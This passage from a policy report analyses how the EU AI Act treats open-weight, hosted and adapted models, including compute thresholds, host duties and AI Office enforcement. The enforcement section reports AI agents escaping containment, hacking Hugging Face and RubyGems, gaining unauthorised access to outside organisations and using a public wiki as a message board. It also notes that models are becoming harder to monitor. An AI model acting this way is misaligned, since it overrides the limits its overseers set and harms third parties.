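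Users have trouble detecting this. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 232,270 chains that lead from a dataset through a model to an application. In 91,067 of them, or 39%, a component with an unknown licence led to a product with a definite one. The 35.5% figure suggests that many copies lose their licence conditions as they are passed on. It is not the rate at which excluded models reach Europe, because these studies cover restrictive terms in general and did not count territorial clauses separately.

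A territorial clause deters only the people who read it. Arunderan, who lives in the EU, asked on a forum whether he could post videos made with Tencent's HunyuanVideo or should avoid the model. He had heard a rumour that somebody had taken down a video because of the licence. A hobbyist who never opened the licence file would not have worried, and Tencent would have had little chance of discovering that he was using the model.

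A developer that excludes the EU does not automatically become responsible again if Europeans obtain the model anyway. The Commission considers whether the developer clearly excluded the EU, not whether the exclusion worked. Europeans can therefore end up running a model for which the developer has no EU obligations and nobody else has written the documentation. A company that quietly encouraged European downloads would have a weaker claim to have excluded the EU.

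### Developers with no presence in the EU

The AI Office's powers are hard to use against a provider that has no staff, customers or money in the EU. Courts elsewhere seldom enforce another government's fines, and a distant developer may ignore a demand for documents or an order to withdraw the model. Such a provider must appoint a representative whom the AI Office can contact, but the open-source exemption removes that duty for smaller open models.

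The AI Office can still act indirectly. It can download the weights and test them itself. Firms that build on a model have the right to complain about its provider, and may know things about a foreign laboratory that the authorities do not. A finding against a model would also deter hospitals, banks and other customers that need to avoid legal trouble, even if the developer ignored the finding.

The pressure this creates depends on how much a developer could lose. Tencent sells cloud services in Europe, so the Commission can threaten its revenue there. A start-up in Shenzhen whose only link to Europe is a page on Hugging Face has far less to lose. Excluding the EU is therefore most useful to companies with European business to protect, but they also lose the most users by doing so.

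Chinese laboratories have the same duties under the Act as any other provider. Zhang points out that the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI also applies to systems built on these laboratories' open models. She puts the systemic-risk threshold at roughly 70 billion parameters, which is misleading because the Act bases it on the number of operations used in training. Alder has 70 billion parameters and falls below the threshold, and Hy3 probably does too, though it has more than four times as many parameters.

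The EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content opened with about 190 signatories. None was a Chinese model developer, and Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company Zhang found among them. She suggests that Chinese developers can expect closer scrutiny in Europe if they stay out of the code, but that signing it and promoting their weights there may hasten restrictions China is considering on the export of its most advanced models. This is her interpretation, and the developers have not said it themselves.

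A laboratory would gain little under the AI Act by releasing its weights from another country, because the Commission treats publishing in a public repository as a way of placing a model on the EU market, wherever the upload comes from. Tencent changed the licence for Hy3 but published both the preview and the final model on Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope. By contrast, if China restricted exports by stopping its laboratories from publishing their best weights abroad, European firms could lose access to new Chinese models even if the developers were willing to meet every EU duty.

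## Who carries the burden when a third party hosts or adapts the model?

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi, and that Anysphere then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a specialist host, under an authorised commercial partnership. A programmer in Lyon who pays for Cursor may therefore rely on Anysphere, Fireworks AI and Moonshot, and the AI Act treats each differently.

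### From published weights to a paying customer

Open weights can pass through several companies before anyone pays for the result. A repository such as Hugging Face stores the files for download. A cloud catalogue such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Model Garden offers many developers' models as part of a general cloud service. A specialist host such as Fireworks mainly runs AI models and may also rent out tools to train them further. A product company builds the model into something people use.

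| Company | Testing | Filtering | Logging | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the model before release | Can train it to refuse requests | Sees nothing on other firms' servers | Can publish a corrected version |
| Repository | Shows the developer's results | None on downloaded copies | Can count downloads but not see use | Can take the file down |
| Cloud catalogue or specialist host | Can test the version it runs | Can offer filters | Can log requests | Can cut off a customer or withdraw the model |
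| Product company | Tests the finished product | Can add filters suited to its users | Can log what its users do | Hears complaints first and can fix the product |

The table shows what each company can do, but how much a host actually does depends on its contract with the customer. On their own pages, hosts can leave much of the work to the customer. For example, NVIDIA offers Kimi K2.5 through its own API but tells customers that building the model into a system requires additional testing with data from their particular use.

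Hugging Face lets developers add a small window to a model's page where visitors can try the model. According to *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), the model's owner keeps full control of the settings, so any safeguards there depend largely on the owner. Cooley warns that a firm running open weights itself may have no supplier to compensate it if the model's output infringes copyright or causes harm. A host may offer such protection, but the customer has to check whether it does.

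### Which companies the AI Act covers

A developer that uploads its model to another firm's repository remains the provider, and the same should be true when a host runs Alder unchanged under the name Alder. The European Commission (2025) defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A host has not developed Alder. Offering a model through a cloud service can count as placing it on the market, but only if the model was not already available in the EU, and a public upload has usually made it available there.

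Hosts may also compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, to run it on cheaper chips. This needs little or no training, so it probably does not make the host a provider. However, customers then use a slightly different model from the one the developer tested.

A host that adds a chat page may take on other duties. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes part of an AI system when someone combines it with components such as a user interface, and that systems carry separate obligations. It can be hard to tell who must meet these obligations. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* reports difficulty determining who must comply when a small developer offers an open image model through Hugging Face's tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to the Act's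 unclear distinction between a model and a system.

The product company is normally the provider of its system but not of the model inside. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes how the company can become the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system in a way that makes it high-risk. A firm that turned a tool for summarising doctors' letters into one that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be in this position. Article 25's duty to agree in writing on information and access would probably cover the host too, once it applies, because the host provides a service to the system by running the model.

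In an earlier paper, the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the Act assumes a largely linear chain from model to system to user. Platforms that host many models have become influential but have no clear place in that chain.

### The one-third rule

A firm that retrains somebody else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when

operations used for the modification > one third of the operations used to train the original model.

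Kimi K2.5 is a convenient example. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for its predecessor, Kimi K2, and Moonshot's own paper, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), adds about 15 trillion more. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model, so both amounts count:

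6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24, or roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

A third of that is 2 × 10^24 operations. To reach this threshold, another firm would have to train Kimi K2.5 on about 10 trillion tokens. A software company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of French medical text uses about 1.9 × 10^19 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but expects more to meet it as firms use more computing power on them.

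A firm above the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it added. Moonshot would keep its duties for the original model. Slaughter and May therefore point out that both companies may have to comply.

If the firm does not know how much computing power went into the original and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it is not.

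| Original model | Threshold if the figure is known | Threshold if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 operations, not systemic-risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Alder Max, 3.6 × 10^25 operations, systemic-risk | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the first row, the threshold is 60 times lower if the firm modifying the model doesn't know the original figure. A firm that uses 10^23 operations for its modification is well below the threshold if the developer has published the figure, but at three times the threshold if the figure is unknown. A developer can therefore increase the burden on firms that adapt its model by withholding the figure.

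Open weights reduce the problem, because anyone can count the parameters and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API may know neither the number of parameters nor the training data. However, the guidelines suggest that control of the weights helps determine who made a modification, so the closed model's developer may count as the modifier. The customer is then less likely to become a provider than if it had retrained open weights.

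### A product company above the threshold

Composer 2 appears to far exceed the one-third threshold. According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the model came from the original. If Kimi K2.5 took 6 × 10^24 operations, Composer 2 took 2.4 × 10^25 in total, of which Anysphere's own training accounts for 1.8 × 10^25, or nine times the threshold.

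*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Anysphere first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The reinforcement learning complicates the calculation because, for models outside the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only computing power that directly contributes to updating the weights, and generating the attempts might not count. But almost nine tenths of Anysphere's computing operations would have to be excluded before the total fell below the one-third threshold.

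When a firm starts from existing weights, the total computing power matters more than the firm's share of it, because the guidelines add the computing power behind those weights to the firm's own. Composer 2's total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the systemic-risk threshold. If Anysphere sells Composer 2 in the EU, it may therefore be the provider of a systemic-risk model, although the model it started from was probably not one. As the provider, it would have to notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. The guidelines require a modifier to document only its own changes, but they don't limit testing for systemic risks in the same way.

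Anysphere could reply that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, because it specialises in programming. That argument may not hold, since the model also searches the web, runs commands, writes plans and answers questions. The company's main benchmark, which it built from its engineers' coding sessions, measures programming ability and would help little in assessing systemic risk.

The successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same version of Kimi K2.5. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Anysphere's share of the total at 85%, which would be 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Because that model doesn't build on another developer's, its documentation would have to cover the whole model.

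### Changes too cheap to count

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of whether the change makes it more dangerous. A November 2026 report by the chairs of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If $5,000 buys 2,000 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that comes to about 2.9 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/700 of the threshold for a model like Kimi K2.5.

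The one-third threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test in the guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safeguards could meet it. But the European Commission states the rule more simply in its FAQ, where firms become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. Someone who spends $5,000 on a modification therefore has little reason to expect the AI Office to investigate.

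Commercial developers can handle some of this by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests a licence term under which anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. The law firm warns that extra terms are riskier for open models, because a developer whose licence restricts modification can lose the open-source exemption. Smaller open developers would therefore have to give up some of their relief from paperwork to pass on responsibility for other people's changes.

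### Do hosts save work or leave a gap?

A host can do once what each customer would otherwise do alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 firms want to use Alder. Running it securely, with filters and logs, costs each firm €30,000 a year, or €6 million in total. A host could set up the same safeguards for €500,000 a year, and each customer would spend another €5,000 adjusting them. With H hosts, the total is

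H × €500,000 + 200 × €5,000.

With one host, the total cost falls to €1.5 million, and with four it falls to €3 million. With ten hosts it is back at €6 million, so nothing is saved. Sharing compliance work is therefore cheapest when few companies host the model, but customers then have the least choice. These totals exclude tests of the finished product, which a host cannot do for everyone because a hospital and a food delivery company need different tests.

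The saving also depends on the host doing the work. A company that only hosts a model has no duties under Article 53 or Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and New York's amended RAISE Act also does not cover companies that only host other developers' models. The GDPR applies to a host that handles personal data, but it does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers may demand safeguards, but they will probably seek protections for themselves, such as confidentiality, before protections for the public.

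A customer who reaches a model through a host receives only a web address to send requests to. The licence terms and the record of where the model came from stay with the host by default. Yuskeselieva calls this an "intermediary gap" in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*.

The open-source exemption widens the gap because, if Alder has a free licence, neither its developer nor the host has to prepare information for product companies. A product company then depends on the model card, the description that developers usually publish with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards are inadequate for this and proposes a fuller template for repositories and cloud catalogues. The product company may still have legal duties for its own system. As Laufer and colleagues' game suggested, weak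 rules for downstream firms can give upstream companies a reason to do less.

When a third party hosts a systemic-risk model such as Alder Max, the developer must report serious incidents, but the host has the logs needed to detect them. Certain hosts of Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 must sign separate agreements, which could also require them to keep logs, install corrected versions and report misuse. Under a standard free licence there is no such agreement, and the developer may not even know who hosts its model.

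Lawmakers could also give hosts duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses requiring companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are and keep records, both when customers train models and when they use them. Monitoring individual requests would intrude more on privacy than monitoring training runs. Rules that cover only the largest cloud companies would miss anyone who runs open weights elsewhere, and strict rules would give misusers a reason to leave those companies.

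### Why firms take open weights through hosts

From April to November 2026, the Republican chairs of the two House committees investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese open-weight models. They attributed adoption to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models, and did not list lighter compliance as a reason. Fortune (2026) quotes DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, as calling a Moonshot model "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", and reports that the start-up Lindy had replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's.

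These firms avoid the Chinese developers' own APIs to keep control of their data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned Airbnb in an April letter that a remote API can expose prompts to systems outside the company's control. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a service provider's infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg, in *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that Chinese companies have no access to any of its data. The committees largely agreed. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports their view that user data is much less likely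 to go straight to China when the models run on American servers.

Security of supply is another motive, especially in Europe. The investor Per Roman says in Startmag's *Why DoorDash, Siemens, and Airbnb Choose Chinese AI* that Europeans now worry more about depending on the United States than on China. A host can keep serving weights it has already downloaded even if the developer's government cuts off later versions. But switching models can be slow. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one that it had embedded in a larger system could take six months.

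A firm that uses a host still has to do the legal checks. Cooley advises customers to confirm that the licence permits their planned use, and to find out whether the developer is subject to trade restrictions and who owns it. Zhipu, for example, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Cooley also recommends tracing the history of any model that has come through an intermediary, and planning for a change in its licence or availability. The host may have much of the information the customer needs.

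The House chairs want to add to these checks. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their recommendations, which include a standard for establishing where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of the AI components inside a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The chairs' report is a political document and its three companies are not a representative sample, but the proposals show how a government can respond when it cannot reach a model's developer. Much of the cost would fall on domestic hosts and product companies. A bill of materials would have disclosed the origin of Composer 2, which users had to discover themselves.

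### How concentrated is hosting?

The best evidence of concentration is for model repositories. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of software for running models on one's own machines, finds that Hugging Face is becoming almost impossible to avoid. The company stores the models and helps convert them into usable formats, and the programs that run them have its download features built in. People who run models locally depend less on large cloud companies but increasingly depend on Hugging Face for the files.

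Reliable market shares for paid hosts are harder to find. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so the developers' sales do not reflect this use. A cloud company's revenue figures combine open models with everything else it sells, and a firm that runs weights on its own servers may leave no public record of doing so.

Hosting may become concentrated in a few companies. A model with a trillion parameters needs hardware that few customers own, and a host with many customers can keep expensive chips busy. Buyers who are unsure about the law may also prefer a well-known cloud company, as websites favoured Google after the GDPR. But several hosts can offer the same open weights, so a dissatisfied customer can switch hosts without changing models, which is impossible with a closed model that only its developer sells. Licences that require hosts to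 negotiate with the developer weaken this advantage, because the developer can then decide which hosts compete.

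## Do these shifts leave authorities with more oversight or less?

Oversight is the ability of public authorities to see what a model can do, test it, learn of incidents and have faults corrected. An authority must first know that the model exists and be able to reach someone responsible for it. The table applies these criteria to four ways of releasing a model. API access gives nearly the same results as a closed product because the developer keeps the weights in both cases.

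| Can authorities… | Closed product | Unrestricted open weights | Weights with market exclusion | Hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn that the model exists? | Yes, once it is on sale | Yes, from the download page | Yes, but not which products contain it | The original, but not always adapted versions |
| test it? | Yes, if the company gives access | Yes, without asking | Yes, without asking | The weights, but the host's version only with its help |
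| hear of incidents? | Often, because the company has logs | Rarely | Rarely, and perhaps nobody has to report them | Only if the host shares its logs |
| have it corrected or withdrawn? | Yes, for all users | Only for future downloads | Only for future downloads, if the developer cooperates | At each host, but not on other copies |
| reach someone responsible? | Yes | Usually | Sometimes only a firm that knows little about the model | The developer, but the host has few duties |

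A developer that moves from open weights to a closed product gives authorities more control after release, but makes them more dependent on the company to test the model. If a developer releases open weights but excludes the EU market, EU authorities are worse off than with an ordinary open release, because the weights still circulate and the developer may have no obligations under EU law. Hosts could provide logs and a quick way to withdraw a model, but the law requires little of them.

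### How the forms differ

Authorities easily learn of models that companies advertise or publish, but they have more trouble with adapted versions. It was users who noticed that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If a Boston company builds an excluded model into a tool and sells it to a hospital in Lyon, the AI Office can find the weights on Hugging Face without knowing that the hospital relies on them.

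Open weights give authorities a clear advantage in testing. An authority can download the model, train a copy to stop refusing harmful requests and see what it can do, all without warning the developer. Authorities can also test closed models, but the company knows about the tests and can influence what the testers see. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hosted weights fall in between, because the version that a host runs may differ slightly from the public file.

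The forms of release differ most once something goes wrong. Suppose Alder Max, the larger of the two invented models, helps attackers break into hospital records. The developer of a closed product can search its logs for similar requests and block them for everyone. A company that hosts open weights can do the same for its own customers, but it has no duty to look. If the attackers run the weights themselves, neither the developer nor a host has logs, and the hospital may never learn which model they used.

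Corrections also reach users of open weights slowly. If a fault in a model as popular as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b goes unnoticed for two months, the model will have had about 6 million downloads before the developer can offer a fix. The number of faulty copies in use would be lower, because one user can download a model many times, but the developer has no way to count them.

Responsibility is clearest when one company develops and sells the product. With open weights, the developer is still responsible but may have no representative in the EU. Market exclusion can shift responsibility to a product company that has never seen the training data.

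### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

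A provider that refuses a request made in such a letter can be fined for the refusal itself, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. These channels matter most where official reports are missing. An employee may know about an incident that a closed developer has not disclosed, and a company that builds on an open model may notice a fault when the model's developer has no access to logs.

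The cases that drew the most attention involved closed developers. In one, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office then sent both companies formal requests.

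The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests. The panel, made up of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed questions. The Office asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a closed developer's logs are less useful than the table suggests, because a record of what a model did helps only if someone can interpret it.

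In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By late November the Commission had not announced a fine or a withdrawal order. It has shown that it can get answers from large closed developers and arrange tests of their models, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can make a developer of open weights correct a fault. The judgements about open weights therefore rest more on how the technology works than on enforcement experience.

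Under draft EU procedural rules, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company under investigation could see the case file only through outside advisers. A large developer already pays such advisers, but for a small laboratory they would be a new expense, and ten years is longer than many start-ups survive.

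### One accountable company

The argument for closed models is that an authority can deal with one company that has the logs and controls every copy. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Cornelißen cites to show how fast a closed model can disappear from customers' software. No government could have done that to a model whose weights were already public. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument for years, and that the company prefers gated access. Under its Project Glasswing, vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws but never receive the weights.

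However, the company learns of an incident first and decides when to tell others. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The company's leadership had known for weeks, according to press reports that Cornelißen cites. Article 55 requires companies to report such incidents without undue delay. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when it was filed. The public first learned on 11 September, from researchers, that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May.

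These cases became known partly because investigators could trace the agents to a company with records. If somebody had run the same attack with a downloaded model, it might have been recorded as an ordinary hack. A count of reported incidents will therefore overstate closed models' share of incidents, so these cases don't show that closed models cause more of them than open models do.

Dependence on the company also affects routine supervision. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, The Future Society and two other organisations object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. If a model's weights are open, an authority can check some evaluation results by repeating the tests. It cannot determine the amount of training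 computation from the weights alone, but it can estimate that amount if it also knows how much data the developer used.

The AI Office is exploring a way to reduce this dependence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The experts would learn more this way than from downloaded weights, since their access could include training data, deployment logs and incident records.

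The European Commission still asks who could grade the evaluators, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an earlier workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. If the company can choose the evaluators and edit their report, embedded evaluation gives authorities better information only when the company wants them to have it.

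### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also keep a model for internal use, without offering even API access, but such a model can still harm other companies. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

Sources disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that a company keeps in-house. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can if the company needs the model to provide a service to others. Andrš also argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. But lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act does not apply to testing, because of its exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

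Much depends on what the model does. If a company uses an internal model to screen every request to its public chatbot, it needs that model to provide the chatbot, and the Commission has a good argument. If researchers only run the model on a benchmark, the exemption fits better. A model that writes code for the next public model is a harder case. Andrš notes that AI companies already say their systems are heavily involved in AI research, so such cases are probably common.

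Internal models do worse than any form of release in the table on three criteria. Authorities may not know a model exists, cannot test it without the company's help, and may hear of an incident only if it affects someone outside the company. But the company can still correct the model or shut it down, and it is clear who is responsible.

The dispute also affects developers' incentives, because if duties begin only at release, a company can postpone them by keeping a strong model in-house for longer while still benefiting from the code and research it produces. Studies of public release decisions would miss this shift. The Commission's reading would remove much of the advantage of waiting, but only for models the AI Office knows about.

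### Independent study and faults that cannot be recalled

Open weights let people who have no agreement with the developer examine a model. A university group can look for dangerous abilities, compare versions and publish what it finds, even if the developer objects. Users of a closed product can also report faults, but the developer can close their accounts or change the model before anyone repeats the test. Published weights stay the same, so another group can check the result years later.

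Open weights can also help the victims of an attack. After the July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial closed models, which refused because of their security rules. It then used open models on its own machines, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. A closed developer could exempt verified defenders from its filters, which is roughly what gated access is for, but a victim needs help within hours and may not have time to apply.

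Finding a fault in open weights doesn't remove it. If a university group discovers that Alder Max can help design a weapon and publishes the finding, the group warns the authorities but also tells attackers which model to download. The group can inform the developer privately first, but the developer can't repair the existing copies. Publishing research on closed models carries a similar risk, but the developer can install a fix before the researchers publish.

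Safeguards built in before release, such as filtered training data, reduce the problem, but users can remove many safeguards with further training. Independent study is therefore most valuable for faults that users want to fix, such as bias or wrong medical advice. A hospital that hears of an error in its model will install the corrected version, but someone who downloaded the model for a dangerous ability will not install a version that removes it.

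### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, appeared while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. In Nvidia's version of the letter, 25 companies and organisations argue that closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect. They say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let many teams find and repair weaknesses. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

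The signatories also concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This weakens their request about demonstrated harms. Regulating only after harm is demonstrated can work for a closed product because the developer can still withdraw it, but developers can't withdraw open weights.

By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) records. Most of them have a commercial interest in open weights:

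| Group | Examples | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Sales of chips and servers to more companies |
| Hosts | Microsoft, Amazon, Fireworks AI | Models to sell access to without training them |
| Developers of open weights | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Fewer limits on their own releases |
| Product companies | DoorDash, Replit, Perplexity | Cheaper models and a choice of suppliers |
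| Developers of mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Freedom to publish their weaker models |

Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open-weight models could raise sales for chip makers such as Nvidia, which published the letter. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are more informative, because cheap open models compete with their main products. But both companies already publish some weights, and the letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing more.

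Anthropic, which did not sign, has an equally clear interest because it sells only closed models and, like OpenAI, was preparing to go public in July. Axios notes that widespread open models could reduce both companies' profit margins.

Amodei makes the strongest case on the other side. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes him as writing that open weights may pose a higher risk because developers can hardly apply guardrails or monitor use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He also disputes that defenders will gain as much as attackers. In Anthropic's statement, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop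 industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but he does not ask for a ban on open weights.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's proposals differ much from a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that they would forbid everything that makes open models good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends that regulators focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone.

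Both camps want testing but disagree about whether it should be compulsory before release and what should happen when a model fails. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter and still sell it. A filter doesn't solve the problem for open weights, so the developer would have to retrain the model or keep it closed. The same test can therefore block an open release and allow a closed one, even if the law treats both alike. Whether that is unfair to open developers or a sensible response to risk depends on how dangerous the tested ability is. Amodei's argument is hard to rebut when the ability is helping with a pandemic weapon, but the benefits of independent study probably matter more when the concern is ordinary programming errors.

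### Would the proposed remedies help?

Lawmakers could change the relative burden of different forms of release, or give authorities better information whatever developers choose. Five proposals do some of each:

| Remedy | Tests it helps with | Shift it would reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded thresholds | Testing, for models just below today's line | Keeping open models small, or releasing larger ones only through an API | Less information about some larger models, or new duties for smaller ones |
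| Duties on hosts | Incidents, correction, responsibility | Leaving monitoring to hosts that do not do it | Logging and staff at every host |
| Shared public evaluations | Testing | Closing a model because tests are expensive | Public money |
| Registration | Existence, responsibility | Market exclusion that hides who answers for a model | Some paperwork, and fewer models for European firms |
| Lighter paperwork with strict testing | Testing | Market exclusion by developers put off by documents | More expensive tests, especially for open weights |

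Graded thresholds would add requirements in stages instead of all at once at 10^25 training operations. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open developer could earn an extra €0.8 million from a model slightly above that threshold but would have to spend €1.4 million on tests and documents. It would stay below the threshold or sell the larger model through an API, where it could skip €0.4 million of tests on altered copies. If the law required only notification, incident reports and basic tests at 10^25, for €0.5 million, and the rest at 3 × 10^25, the developer would publish the larger model.

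The AI Office would then know less about models between the two steps. It could avoid this by starting the steps lower, at 5 × 10^24, but Alder's developer would have to pay for tests that the law does not require today. Above the highest step, open-weight models would still cost more to test than models offered through an API.

Hosts of systemic-risk models could be required to keep logs, report serious incidents to the developer and the AI Office, and replace faulty versions. This would give hosted weights most of the advantages of a closed product while preserving a choice of suppliers. If compliance cost each host €500,000 a year, the invented figure used earlier, that would be 1% of revenue for a host that takes in €50 million and 25% for one that takes in €2 million. Small hosts might stop offering such models, which would strengthen the large cloud companies, much as the GDPR briefly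 strengthened Google. The duties would also not cover people who run the weights themselves, including those with the most to hide.

An authority or a publicly funded institute could run tests that a small laboratory cannot afford. It could test each important open model, including altered copies, and publish the results that are safe to share. Testing the altered copies would cost €0.4 million per model, or €12 million a year for 30 models. Adding the basic tests, at about €1 million per model, would bring the total to about €42 million a year. Public testers could also examine excluded models, since they need only the weights.

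However, a developer that expects outsiders to test its model for free may do less testing itself, as the generalist did in Laufer and colleagues' game. If outside testers must wait for the public download, their results also come too late to prevent the release, though they can still inform users. To get results before release, developers would have to give testers the weights in advance, and the testers would have to guard them as carefully as a closed developer guards its own.

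*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before public deployment, report its size, training computation, data, security and test results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The register would mostly collect information developers already have, and it would not require licenses or set mandatory standards. Governments would fine developers that fail to register, and firms that use a frontier model would have to check that it is registered.

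For excluded and adapted models, the register check is the most useful part of the proposal. Before selling in Lyon, a product company in Boston would have to name the model inside its tool and find it on the register. A host would have to do the same before offering the model. The cost to developers would probably be modest, similar to the cost of the quarterly reports the US government proposed in 2024.

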